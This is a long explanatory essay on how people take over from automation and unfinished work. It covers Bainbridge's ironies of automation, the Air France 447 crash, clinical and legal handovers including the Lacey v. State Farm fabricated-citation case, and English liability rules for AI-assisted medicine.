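Taking over from software in real time is harder than most reviews. The person has to resume work she wasn't doing, without preparation, and often because something has already failed. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to keep flying while she works out what is wrong, whereas a lawyer who finds something odd in a draft can stop and look into it.

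### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are badly placed to take back control from software. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but can only automate the parts they understand well. The operator keeps the rest, which usually includes dealing with abnormal conditions.

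When software hands back control, the operator is less able to deal with problems, partly because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may handle the process like a beginner. If the readings then look strange, she can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or she misjudged her last adjustment.

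The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds can't do this and must decide with very little information.

Telling someone to watch more closely doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Having them write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, software that steers against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre might keep a car straight until the tyre was almost flat.

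Bainbridge's last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She argues from earlier studies rather than an experiment, but many of the problems she described appeared in a well-documented accident 26 years later.

### The last four minutes of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in July 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

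The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet. The captain had left to rest eight minutes earlier, so one co-pilot was flying and the other was monitoring. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers also dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose.

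| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flying pilot announces that he has the controls and begins to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand display shows a valid speed again, but the aircraft has climbed and lost about 50 knots |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
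| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again, but the aircraft is already outside its safe flying range |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling rapidly |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault lasted about a minute. The flying pilot's inputs, rather than the ice, took the aircraft outside its safe range, and it stayed stalled until it hit the sea. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that the initial problem was a "simple" loss of airspeed information.

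The interface made this harder to understand. The screen listed consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting, but no message identified the cause. A separate alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have drowned it out. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and came back on its own. When the stall warning began, the bars pointed toward a slight climb.

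The stall warning was also misleading. The software rejected measurements of the wings' angle to the air whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and without them the warning stopped, so it could go silent when the stall was at its worst. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

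Training had not prepared the co-pilots for this. Neither had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger, and had known to expect them. Their courses had taught them that shaking could mean either a stall or flying too fast, although on this aircraft it occurs only near a stall. The BEA suspected that the pilot at the controls feared he was flying too fast, because he reduced thrust and later tried to extend the speedbrakes.

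In earlier incidents in which crews lost their airspeed readings, pilots had also tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. The BEA therefore thought that other crews might react to the first warnings in the same way.

Coordination between the pilots broke down too. The captain had left without formally naming who was in charge, though he had implied it was the flying pilot, who was much less experienced than his colleague. Leadership passed to the monitoring pilot without either of them saying so. The monitoring pilot told his colleague several times to descend, but then concentrated on calling the captain back. He later took the controls, and the flying pilot took them back almost immediately without announcing it. When the captain returned, the co-pilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. He had missed the events that would have explained the loss of control, and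 there was little time to ask about them.

The accident supports Bainbridge's point about practice more clearly than her point about awareness. The co-pilots had been discussing the weather and had changed course two minutes earlier, so they were not idle. They identified the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds, but they couldn't find the right procedure while struggling to fly the aircraft by hand. The BEA found that the safety system relied on a crew first steadying the aircraft and then diagnosing the fault. This crew failed to steady the aircraft, so they had little chance of diagnosing the fault.

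### Ten seconds to take over a car

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver must take over when it asks. Under UN Regulation 157, an international rule for such cars, this request is called a transition demand and lasts ten seconds. In that time, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h.

Tests of drivers taking back control should record how long they take to recognise the hazard ahead and choose a sensible response, as well as how long they take to put their hands on the wheel. The flying pilot on Air France 447 announced almost at once that he had the controls, but within about ten seconds he had raised the nose to a dangerous angle. A test that stopped timing when he took the controls would have counted this as an excellent takeover.

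Drivers may not know when they are ready to take back control. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving systems overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were actively driving. Having the car wait for the driver to press a "ready" button would therefore not be much safer, because the driver might press it before understanding the surrounding traffic.

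How far people disengage while the car drives is less certain. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed results from earlier research on cars that the driver must supervise throughout, as the safety driver in Tempe was supposed to. Some studies found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, but others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving. Some also recorded many more glances away from the road. A driver who is free to do something else until the car alerts her to take over will probably know even less about the traffic.

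Cars, unlike aircraft, can stop. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, but it gives designers a fallback if the driver doesn't respond. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and observed that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If Bainbridge is right, people should cope worse with a failure when the software had been doing more of the work. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues tested this with 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off in which people with more automation performed better and had less work while the software functioned, but were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack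 effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated and correlated the ranks with performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for resuming the task by hand after a breakdown, which only nine of the experiments measured.

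The consequences of failure seemed to worsen most when software went from analysing information to choosing an action. X-ray software takes this step when it goes from outlining a shadow to classing the image as normal. Only six experiments compared the two kinds of system, and not all of them tested what happened after a failure. The finding is therefore a reason to be careful at that point in a workflow, but not a reliable safety limit.

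Critics doubt that the trade-off applies to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, mostly on laboratory tasks. The others included one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. More automation made no difference to the controllers on any measure. It improved the pilots' routine performance, but the meta-analysis has no result for how they coped after a breakdown.

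The same two researchers also tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that the crews' awareness rose as software carried out more of a procedure. They found no drawback to the added automation when something failed.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to this test:

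- **The wrong thing failed.** A valve in the plant stuck, but the software that guided the crew kept working. Good software might well help people to deal with a stuck valve.
- **The awareness measure was too general.** Crews rated which readings were important, which an expert could know without knowing what the readings currently were.
- **The experiment did not measure routine performance.** Without it, nobody could see whether a gain in routine work came with a loss after failure.
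- **There may have been too few crews.** Each condition had eight, which might not be enough to reveal a difference.
- **The crews' own opinions fitted the trade-off.** They reported feeling less involved as automation increased.

The first objection is the most serious, because an experiment in which the software never fails can't show what happens when people have to manage without it. Wickens and colleagues accept that their own evidence from real workplaces is thin and say the question is open. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) kept to their sceptical conclusion.

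The debate has since shifted to what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents to show how complicated such failures are in safety-critical work. On Air France 447, for example, the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable data, which is arguably what it should have done, but the flight director kept displaying guidance. An experiment that only switches the software off would not reproduce that combination.

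*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people in an air traffic control simulation who had two layers of software, one of which highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. The results suggest that when the more advanced layer fails, the simpler one can help people if it still works. If both fail, having two layers can make things worse, because people rely on the highlighting to direct their attention. A hospital that adds a second program as a backup should therefore check that the same fault can't disable both.

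### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft makers and airlines could save on crew if automation replaced one of the two pilots for part of a flight. Under one proposal, both pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. A more ambitious version would have only one pilot on board.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, examined both ideas and concluded in 2025 that flying with one pilot in the cruise "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" to be as safe as flying with two in current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before going further. The unresolved risks include a pilot falling ill, becoming drowsy or making a mistake that no colleague is there to notice, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out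 Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

EASA required evidence that flying with one pilot would be as safe as the old arrangement, and the evidence fell short. That doesn't prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and argues that automation can't replace a pilot without reducing safety. Its members' jobs depend partly on this question, but the risks it lists largely match those in the trade press.

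Air France 447 shows why the resting pilot is a weak backup. The captain was back within 100 seconds, but by then the situation was almost unrecoverable. If only one co-pilot had been in the cockpit, nobody would have been there to tell him to descend. But two pilots at the controls did not prevent the crash, so the benefit of a second person depends on how well the two have learned to work together.

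### What hospitals can use from this

Bainbridge's advice on takeovers depends on how fast the process changes and whether it can stop safely. The medical examples below are hypothetical:

| If the process... | Bainbridge's advice | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Can stop easily and cheaply | Shut it down automatically | Software can't classify a routine X-ray, so the image waits for a radiologist |
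| Will stay steady for several minutes | Let a person work out the problem, then act | A pump that adjusts a ward patient's insulin stops working |
| Leaves less time than that | Use a well-practised response to gain time | A ventilator fails during surgery, and staff pump air by hand while they look for the fault |
| Can do serious harm within seconds | Rely on an automatic response, or don't build the system | A surgical robot's arm moves towards an artery |

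Operating theatres are the closest medical equivalent of a cockpit, because a team usually can't pause an operation and resume it the next day. Wickens and colleagues illustrate their trade-off with surgery, where they expect a highly automated system for guiding a surgeon's instruments to help more than a simple one when it works and do more harm when it fails.

The crash suggests some precautions for such a system. Its alarms should identify the cause of a problem as well as the consequences. If it loses track of the instruments, its guidance should disappear and stay off until the surgeon has checked it, rather than coming back automatically as the flight director did. Surgical teams should practise failures they don't expect, and whoever takes control should say so aloud. These precautions cost little compared with redesigning the software, but a hospital would still have to test whether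 they work in an operating theatre.

Staying attentive is a problem in live monitoring even when nobody has to touch the controls. A nurse who watches patients' readings for hours needs alarms, and, as Bainbridge pointed out, someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working. A doctor supervising the medical chat service Mo has an easier task because she can usually read the conversation before she takes it over, and most patients can wait a minute for an answer. Her position is more like a pilot's only if a patient describes an emergency.

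Planting errors to keep reviewers alert could also make them distrust the software. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer that seems to fail more often. They may then do all the work themselves and check the computer as well, which happened in one study she cites. A hospital could reduce this risk by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it had planted, so that they could still judge how reliable the software was.

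### Work that can wait

Most of the medical and legal work discussed so far doesn't involve a takeover in this sense. An X-ray looks the same an hour later, and a radiologist who receives one from the software can spend 15 minutes on the patient's history before deciding. A prescription renewal can also wait if the patient still has tablets left, as can a court document due next week. In these cases, a hospital or law firm has little reason to measure how many seconds a person needs to respond.

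Loss of skill still matters in slow work, because a radiologist who has forgotten how to recognise a faint tumour won't necessarily find it by looking for longer. Software can also hide a growing problem. If it fills gaps in patients' records with its best guesses without flagging them, staff may not notice that a hospital's records system has stopped sending test results.

Work that can wait also becomes urgent if the software hands it to a person too late. A lawyer who receives a half-finished filing an hour before the deadline must act on little information, much like Bainbridge's operator. The firm can avoid this by requiring the software to pass on any doubtful filing several days before it is due.

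## What gets lost when unfinished work changes hands

A lawyer who receives a half-finished filing several days early has time to think, but she knows only what came with it. If nobody tells her that the citations are unchecked, she may spend those days on something else. A doctor who takes over a patient at the end of a colleague's shift, or a case that software has deferred, also knows only what was passed on.

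### What a handover has to carry

Whoever takes over needs to know:

- what the previous person did, such as drafting two of three arguments
- what she left undone, such as checking the citations
- where her facts came from, such as a court database, a client or a chatbot
- what she doubts, such as whether an old decision is still good law
- what has to happen next, who will do it and by when

Unfinished checks are especially easy to lose because a document doesn't show which ones its author skipped. For example, a paragraph with ten citations looks the same whether or not anyone has opened the cases.

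People also leave things out because looking them up takes effort. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Yang and colleagues on junior doctors preparing for handovers. The doctors were more likely to rely on memory when a fact took longer to verify, and they made more errors as a result.

A complete list of facts can still be a poor handover if the recipient has to work out what they mean. "Potassium 5.9" gives the next doctor a blood test result, but "Potassium is rising, so repeat the test at 8 pm and call the kidney team if it passes 6" also gives a warning and a plan.

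### The I-PASS study

The best evidence on handovers comes from hospital doctors changing shifts. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* spells out the five items of I-PASS, a checklist named after their initials. The last column adds a legal equivalent.

| Item | In a hospital | In a half-finished court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | When the filing is due and what a missed deadline would cost |
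| Patient summary | Why she is in hospital and what has happened so far | The claim, and the arguments drafted so far |
| Action list | Tests and treatments still to do | Sections to write and citations to check |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might go wrong and how to respond | What to argue if the main precedent turns out not to help |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points back | The new lawyer confirms what she has agreed to do |

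The last item gives the outgoing doctor a chance to correct a misunderstanding before she goes home, which a written note alone doesn't do.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied the introduction of I-PASS, a handover programme for residents (doctors in specialist training), at nine hospitals. They describe a programme that combined a checklist with communication training, observation of handovers by senior doctors, and a campaign to keep the new habits going.

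The researchers compared error rates before and after the change, across 10,740 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review gives the figures for errors, and Medical Xpress (2014) gives those for preventable harm, meaning injuries caused by an error.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Length of the spoken handover, per patient | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

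That is one preventable injury fewer for roughly every 70 admissions, with no significant change in how long the handovers took.

The programme may not have caused the whole fall, since other safety work at the nine hospitals could have contributed. Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?*, a software company's review of the evidence, points out that the study had no randomisation and no control group over the same period. However, HospiMedica's *Improved Patient Handoffs Reduce Hospital Errors* reports that injuries nobody could have prevented stayed at about three per 100 admissions. Those injuries would probably have become rarer too if the later patients had been healthier.

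The study also cannot show which part of the programme mattered. A hospital that only adds five headings to an electronic form, without the training and observation, has little reason to expect a 30% fall in preventable injuries.

### Whether better handovers keep patients safer

The evidence from later studies is stronger for I-PASS improving handovers than for it preventing harm. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022), Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of the nine elements they tracked had improved after 18 months, but they found no statistically significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections. Readmissions and complications have many causes besides poor communication, so a real benefit could have been too small to detect.

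*Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, found that every I-PASS element improved. The hospital had fragmented information systems and was short of supplies, so the checklist does not seem to depend on expensive technology. But this finding is again about the quality of handovers, and a small before-and-after audit can't establish how the improvements affected patients.

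*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats it as an open question whether experienced doctors benefit as much as residents. Getting staff to keep using the checklist is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Software can therefore help with a handover by prompting a person for the right items, without writing anything.

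I-PASS has no separate item for the source of a fact. This may matter little between two doctors who can both open the patient's record and ask each other questions. It matters more when a language model has written part of the summary, because the reader can't tell from a fluent sentence whether it came from a blood test, a patient's recollection or no source at all.

### Notes drafted by language models

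Hospitals have begun using language models to write handover notes from patients' records. Bishop and colleagues summarise three studies of this:

- Hartman and colleagues compared a model's notes with doctors' own notes for patients in emergency departments. They measured completeness automatically and also had clinicians assess usefulness and risks to patients. They concluded that the notes could be useful but needed careful safety evaluation before hospitals relied on them.
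- Genes and colleagues asked emergency clinicians to review AI-written summaries. The clinicians found omissions and mischaracterisations, so a person still had to check the text.
- Chen and colleagues studied nurses' handover notes in several hospitals. The software saved documentation time, but it worked from tightly constrained instructions and a nurse had to verify each note.

These results support using a model to write a first draft that the outgoing clinician then corrects. They do not support sending the draft straight to the next clinician. Research on speech-recognition notes has shown that omissions are hard to find even for a doctor who took part in the conversation, and a doctor arriving for the night shift has no memory of it to compare the note with.

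Discharge summaries carry a greater risk of this kind because they pass a patient's care from the hospital to a family doctor who may never speak to the hospital team. If the draft leaves out a blood test that needs repeating in two weeks, the family doctor may not learn that it is due. Some systems for writing these summaries use explicit rules to restrict the content and record the source of each statement. This helps a reviewer trace an invented statement, but not find an omitted test, because the draft contains no statement about it to trace.

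Researchers often score a draft by how much its wording overlaps with a reference text written by a clinician. This score is easy to compute but can be badly misleading. If the reference is "Patient is allergic to penicillin and takes warfarin daily," a draft that reads "Patient is not allergic to penicillin and takes warfarin daily" contains all nine of its words but could kill the patient. "Penicillin allergy. On warfarin." shares only two of the nine words, but a busy doctor might prefer it to the original. Overlap may still be useful for finding drafts that are far off the subject, but it can't replace checking whether each important fact is present and correct.

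Clinicians' ratings are better but have a similar weakness if the raters see only the note. A rater can then judge the note clear and safe without knowing it omits the patient's kidney disease.

### Combining a log with a person's account

A handover often draws on two incomplete sources of information. A hospital's computer can record exactly when a nurse gave a drug, but it may not include what the patient told her. The nurse remembers the conversation but may get the time wrong. Bishop and colleagues have designed a method called structured state reconciliation for combining the two sources before a language model writes the handover.

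Their system stores the situation as a graph, which here means a set of people, objects and places joined by simple facts. One kind of fact gives a location, such as "Lily is in Room 1". Another gives a relation, such as "Lily needs medicine". A third holds a vague direction, such as "someone in the west hall is waiting for a message", until the system can work out who that is. Each fact keeps a label for its source. The method has five steps:

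1. A fixed program turns the computer's log into facts. A language model rewrites the person's report in short standard sentences, and a second fixed program turns those into facts.
2. The system works out which descriptions refer to the same person or thing, for example that "the patient in Room 1" is Lily.
3. It compares the two sets of facts and marks each one from the report as confirmed by the log, new or in conflict with it. If they conflict, it keeps both versions.
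4. It removes facts that later events have overtaken. "Lily needs medicine" goes if the log shows that she received it afterwards.
5. It arranges what remains by place and unfinished task, and a language model writes the report from that.

Keeping both versions in the third step is the most useful idea for medicine. If a patient's bottle and her pharmacy record show different doses, software that shows both leaves the clinical decision to the doctor instead of silently making it by picking one.

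### How well the method worked

Bishop and colleagues tested the method with 13 students and a computer game loosely based on a hospital ward. Each player had ten minutes to fetch items for five patients and carry messages between them and the staff. Halfway through, the game switched to a memory puzzle for two minutes. Nobody could finish everything, so every player had five tasks to hand over. Each had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The game logged movements and deliveries but not conversations, in which patients explained what they needed.

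The researchers then estimated how much searching each report would save a newcomer and how much effort its false statements would waste. The reconciled reports saved a median of 549 units of search effort, compared with 159 for the players' own reports. They also saved significantly more than reports based on the log alone.

Accounting for false statements changed the results. The last column below combines the search effort that a report did not save with three times the penalty for its false statements. Lower figures are better in both columns.

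| Report | Median cost of false statements | Median combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own | 136 | 1,151 |
| Log alone | 0 | 275 |
| Log and player's report, reconciled | 46 | 370 |
| Log and player's report, given straight to the same language model | 180 | 773 |

The reconciled reports were much more accurate than those the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote directly from the two sources. Without the intermediate steps, the model repeated players' mistakes and invented details. But the log alone scored highest on the combined measure, because players misremembered names and places that could not always be corrected from the log. Bishop and colleagues chose the measure's threefold penalty for false statements by hand and use the measure only for description. A smaller penalty would favour the reconciled reports. In a hospital, the right penalty depends on which fact is wrong, since a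 wrong drug dose is far more dangerous than a wrong room number.

Most of the method's advantage disappeared with a newer model. GPT-5.6 Terra had a median combined cost of 203 when the researchers gave it both sources directly, compared with 233 when it used the five steps. A hospital with access to a strong model may therefore gain little accuracy from the steps, but it could still want the labelled facts because they let an investigator find out later where an error entered. The method may also suit a hospital that has to run a smaller model. GPT-4.1 mini saved about as much search effort with the five steps as the newer model did without them.

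A comparison of long and short reports bears on the problem with word overlap. The researchers produced a long version of each reconciled report, with all the information the system had, and a short version limited to what a successor would need. The short versions contained a median of 52% of the available facts and the long ones 68%, but the estimated search effort saved was about the same. A score that rewarded completeness would have ranked the long reports higher.

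The method has two gaps that matter for clinical use. It records the source of each fact but leaves it out of the finished report, so the reader still can't tell a logged event from a player's memory. It also discards advice based on experience, such as which rooms to check first, which made up an average of 35% of the clauses in players' reports. A nurse's remark that a patient gets confused in the evenings could be lost in the same way. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding a separate section for such comments, marked as unverified.

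Nobody in the study used one of these reports to take over a game. The savings were calculated from the game's map and rules, so the experiment shows what the reports contained but not whether a successor would have done better with them.

### How an unchecked outline reached a court

*Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025) was an insurance dispute in a federal court in California. The court file includes sworn statements from the lawyers, so readers can follow a bad handover almost hour by hour. The court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle one part of the case on its behalf. He had to decide whether the insurer could withhold certain documents as privileged. On 7 April he asked both sides for a further brief, due a week later.

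The plaintiff, Jackie Lacey, had lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. A partner at Ellis George was busy preparing for a trial, so he did quick research with three AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI and Google Gemini). On 9 April he emailed K&L Gates an outline that contained case citations, but did not mention that he had used AI. An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief from this outline and his own research, and on 13 April the Ellis George partner said that his firm would finalise and file it.

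| Lawyer | What he did about the citations | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Partner at Ellis George | Sent them without checking them | Those drafting the brief would check them |
| Associate at K&L Gates | Checked the cases he had found himself | Ellis George had already checked the ones in the outline |
| Partner at K&L Gates | Commented on the draft in general terms | Ellis George would check them all before filing |

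About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner found the argument persuasive and looked up the authorities to learn more. He could not find one of the cases, and a long quotation from another was not in that decision. He emailed the lawyers about these two problems at about 4 pm on the day of filing.

About two hours later, the lawyers sent a corrected brief that dealt with the two citations Wilner had asked about but left around half a dozen other AI errors in place, apparently including a second non-existent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*. The associate's covering email thanked Wilner and said the two citations had been included by accident. The K&L Gates partner thought only those two were affected, probably because of formatting problems during filing. Wilner learned that AI was involved only when he demanded sworn explanations.

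Wilner concluded that the firms' conduct, taken together, was "tantamount to bad faith". He struck out the briefs and refused Lacey's requests for the disputed documents, although she had done nothing wrong. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100: $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs. Lacey did not have to pay, and he did not penalise any lawyer individually.

The usual protection against false citations is an opponent who looks them up, but here both sides filed at the same time and neither could reply. If Wilner had trusted the brief, the invented authorities could have ended up in his own decision, and he said they nearly did.

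### The item missing from the outline

The outline included no note of where the citations came from, no warning that they were unchecked and no name of anyone responsible for checking them. Wilner strongly criticised the partner for hiding the AI's role because this exposed his colleagues to a risk they didn't know about. If the associate had known that AI was involved, he would probably have looked up every case.

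But the lack of a named checker explains more of what happened. The Ellis George partner knew he had used AI and still let the brief go out unchecked. He supplied replacements for the two citations that Wilner had questioned but did not check the rest. He was also unsure whether some mistakes were his own copying errors, which a warning about AI would not have covered. A short note could have dealt with both risks: "I have not checked these citations. The associate will open every case before we file."

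The source of the citations mattered more after Wilner's email. Two bad citations might be typing errors, but if the K&L Gates lawyers had known that both came from software that sometimes invents cases, they would have had good reason to suspect everything else in the outline.

Ellis George later told Wilner that the partner had described his notes as "not intended to be a guide", but this caution was too general. Readers could take it to mean that the arguments were tentative without realizing that a cited case might be imaginary. K&L Gates had a strict policy that blocked its lawyers from AI tools until they had trained on them. The policy kept anyone there from using AI on the brief, but the errors came by email from another firm. A firm therefore needs to check the material it receives as well as control the tools its own staff use.

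### A record for one prescription renewal

Software that stops partway through a case can fill in much of a handover record automatically. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes that it pass on the original request, the conversation so far, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason it stopped. The list is sensible but omits who must act next.

Xu's experiment provides little evidence on whether the list works. A prototype with the handover feature succeeded in 83.6% of its 517 runs, compared with 75.8% of 512 runs without it. But the prototype handed work to a person only three times, and one of those handovers led to success, so handovers can't explain the difference. The average run without the feature lasted about ten millionths of a second, which suggests the runs were simulated rather than real work.

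In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman asks an online service to renew her apixaban, which prevents blood clots. The software finds a more recent prescription for a different dose, so the rules of Utah's pilot would require it to pass the case to a doctor.

| Part of the record | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Call the patient today. She may be taking twice the intended dose and could bleed. | Software's comparison of the two doses |
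| Request | Renew apixaban 5 mg, twice a day, for 90 days | Patient, Tuesday 10:05 |
| Done | Checked her identity, read the bottle label, searched the dispensing records, asked about symptoms and other medicines | Software's log |
| Not done | Nobody has contacted the prescriber. The software has not seen a kidney test or her full medical record. It has not sent a renewal. | Software's log |
| First account of the dose | 5 mg twice a day, supplied in June | Photograph of the label |
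| Second account of the dose | 2.5 mg twice a day, supplied on 12 September | Dispensing records |
| Patient's account | Still takes the 5 mg tablets, has five days' supply left, does not remember a change | Patient, Tuesday 10:09 |
| Doubt | The prescriber may have lowered the dose on purpose. Someone else may have collected the new tablets for her. | Unconfirmed |
| Next action and owner | Dr Reyes calls the patient by noon to ask about bleeding and what she took today, then calls the prescriber by 4 pm to confirm the dose. | Duty rota |
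| If that fails | If the prescriber's office does not answer by 4 pm, Dr Reyes calls its on-call doctor. | Clinic's rules |
| Confirmation | "Possible double dose. I'll call her now and won't renew until I've confirmed the dose." | Dr Reyes, Tuesday 11:20 |

A message reading "Dose mismatch, please review" would also be true, but a doctor with a long queue might leave it until just before the tablets ran out on Sunday. She can see from the first entry that the danger is today's dose, not the tablets running out.

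The row for work not done helps prevent the mistake in *Lacey*. Without it, Dr Reyes could assume that the software had already contacted the prescriber, or that somebody had seen a recent kidney test. The two accounts of the dose stay separate for the same reason that Bishop and colleagues preserve conflicting facts. If the software had summarized them as "patient takes 5 mg", it would have hidden the one fact that makes the case urgent.

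Dr Reyes's confirmation is harder to arrange with software than with the outgoing doctor, who can correct a mistake in it at once. Software could at least compare her reply with the record and alert her if she had entered the wrong dose or missed the deadline. It should also keep the case open until she accepts it, and send it to another doctor if she doesn't do so within a set time. Otherwise the log would show a completed handover even though nobody knew they had to call the patient.

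A clinic could test such a record before relying on it. It could take past cases where it knows the right answer, give some doctors the full record and others only the short message, and compare how quickly and safely they act. It should also remove an important fact from some of the records to see whether the doctors notice.

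## Who is held liable when responsibility is split

Suppose nobody had called the woman who might be taking a double dose of apixaban, and she had suffered a serious bleed. She could blame Dr Reyes for overlooking the message, the clinic for giving Dr Reyes too long a queue, or the software company for failing to mark the case as urgent. A court would have to decide which of them should pay. Its decision would also affect later patients, because a clinic or company that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Liability therefore does the most good when it falls on someone who could have prevented the harm.

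### Negligence, employers' liability and product liability

An injured patient in England has three main ways to claim compensation:

- **Negligence:** Someone owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard the law expects, and so caused the harm.
- **Employer's liability:** An employer pays for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.
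- **Product liability:** A manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful.

English courts have had little chance to apply these rules to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, gives the taskforce's view of how the rules would apply to unintended harm. The judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the taskforce, whose members include barristers and academics. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the statement does not bind the courts. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the statement's main theme is that existing English law can deal with AI without a special framework.

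AI has no legal personality, so a patient can't sue the software and has to find a person or organisation that was at fault, or a product that was defective.

### One missed brain bleed

Suppose a 50-year-old man arrives at an English hospital with signs of a stroke. The emergency doctor wants to give him t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding in the brain much worse, so she orders a CT scan. A radiologist reads it with the help of software and wrongly reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug and suffers permanent brain damage.

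Who is liable depends partly on what the software did:

| | Radiologist | Hospital | Software maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software found the bleed and she dismissed the warning | Negligent unless responsible colleagues would defend her decision | Pays if she was negligent | Probably not liable, since its product worked |
| The software and the radiologist both missed it | Negligent if a competent radiologist should have seen it | Pays if she was negligent, or if it chose a poor tool or trained her badly | Liable if it was careless, or possibly if the software was defective |
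| The software cleared the scan alone | Probably not liable, since she never saw it | An obvious target, since it chose to rely on the software | More exposed than in the other cases |

The last row is hypothetical, because UK rules still require a person to sign each report.

A court would apply the *Bolam* test to the radiologist, judging whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what she did. That opinion must also stand up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects this test to remain central when doctors use AI. A mistake alone doesn't make her negligent. If the bleed was so faint that many competent radiologists would have missed it, she has a good defence. Her defence is much weaker if the software marked the bleed and she didn't look again, or if she never understood what the software could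 and couldn't detect.

A doctor could also be negligent for not using software. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is good at finding tumours. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* says negligence depends on whether a competent member of the profession would have used the system. As such software becomes normal in radiology, doctors may find it harder to justify working without it.

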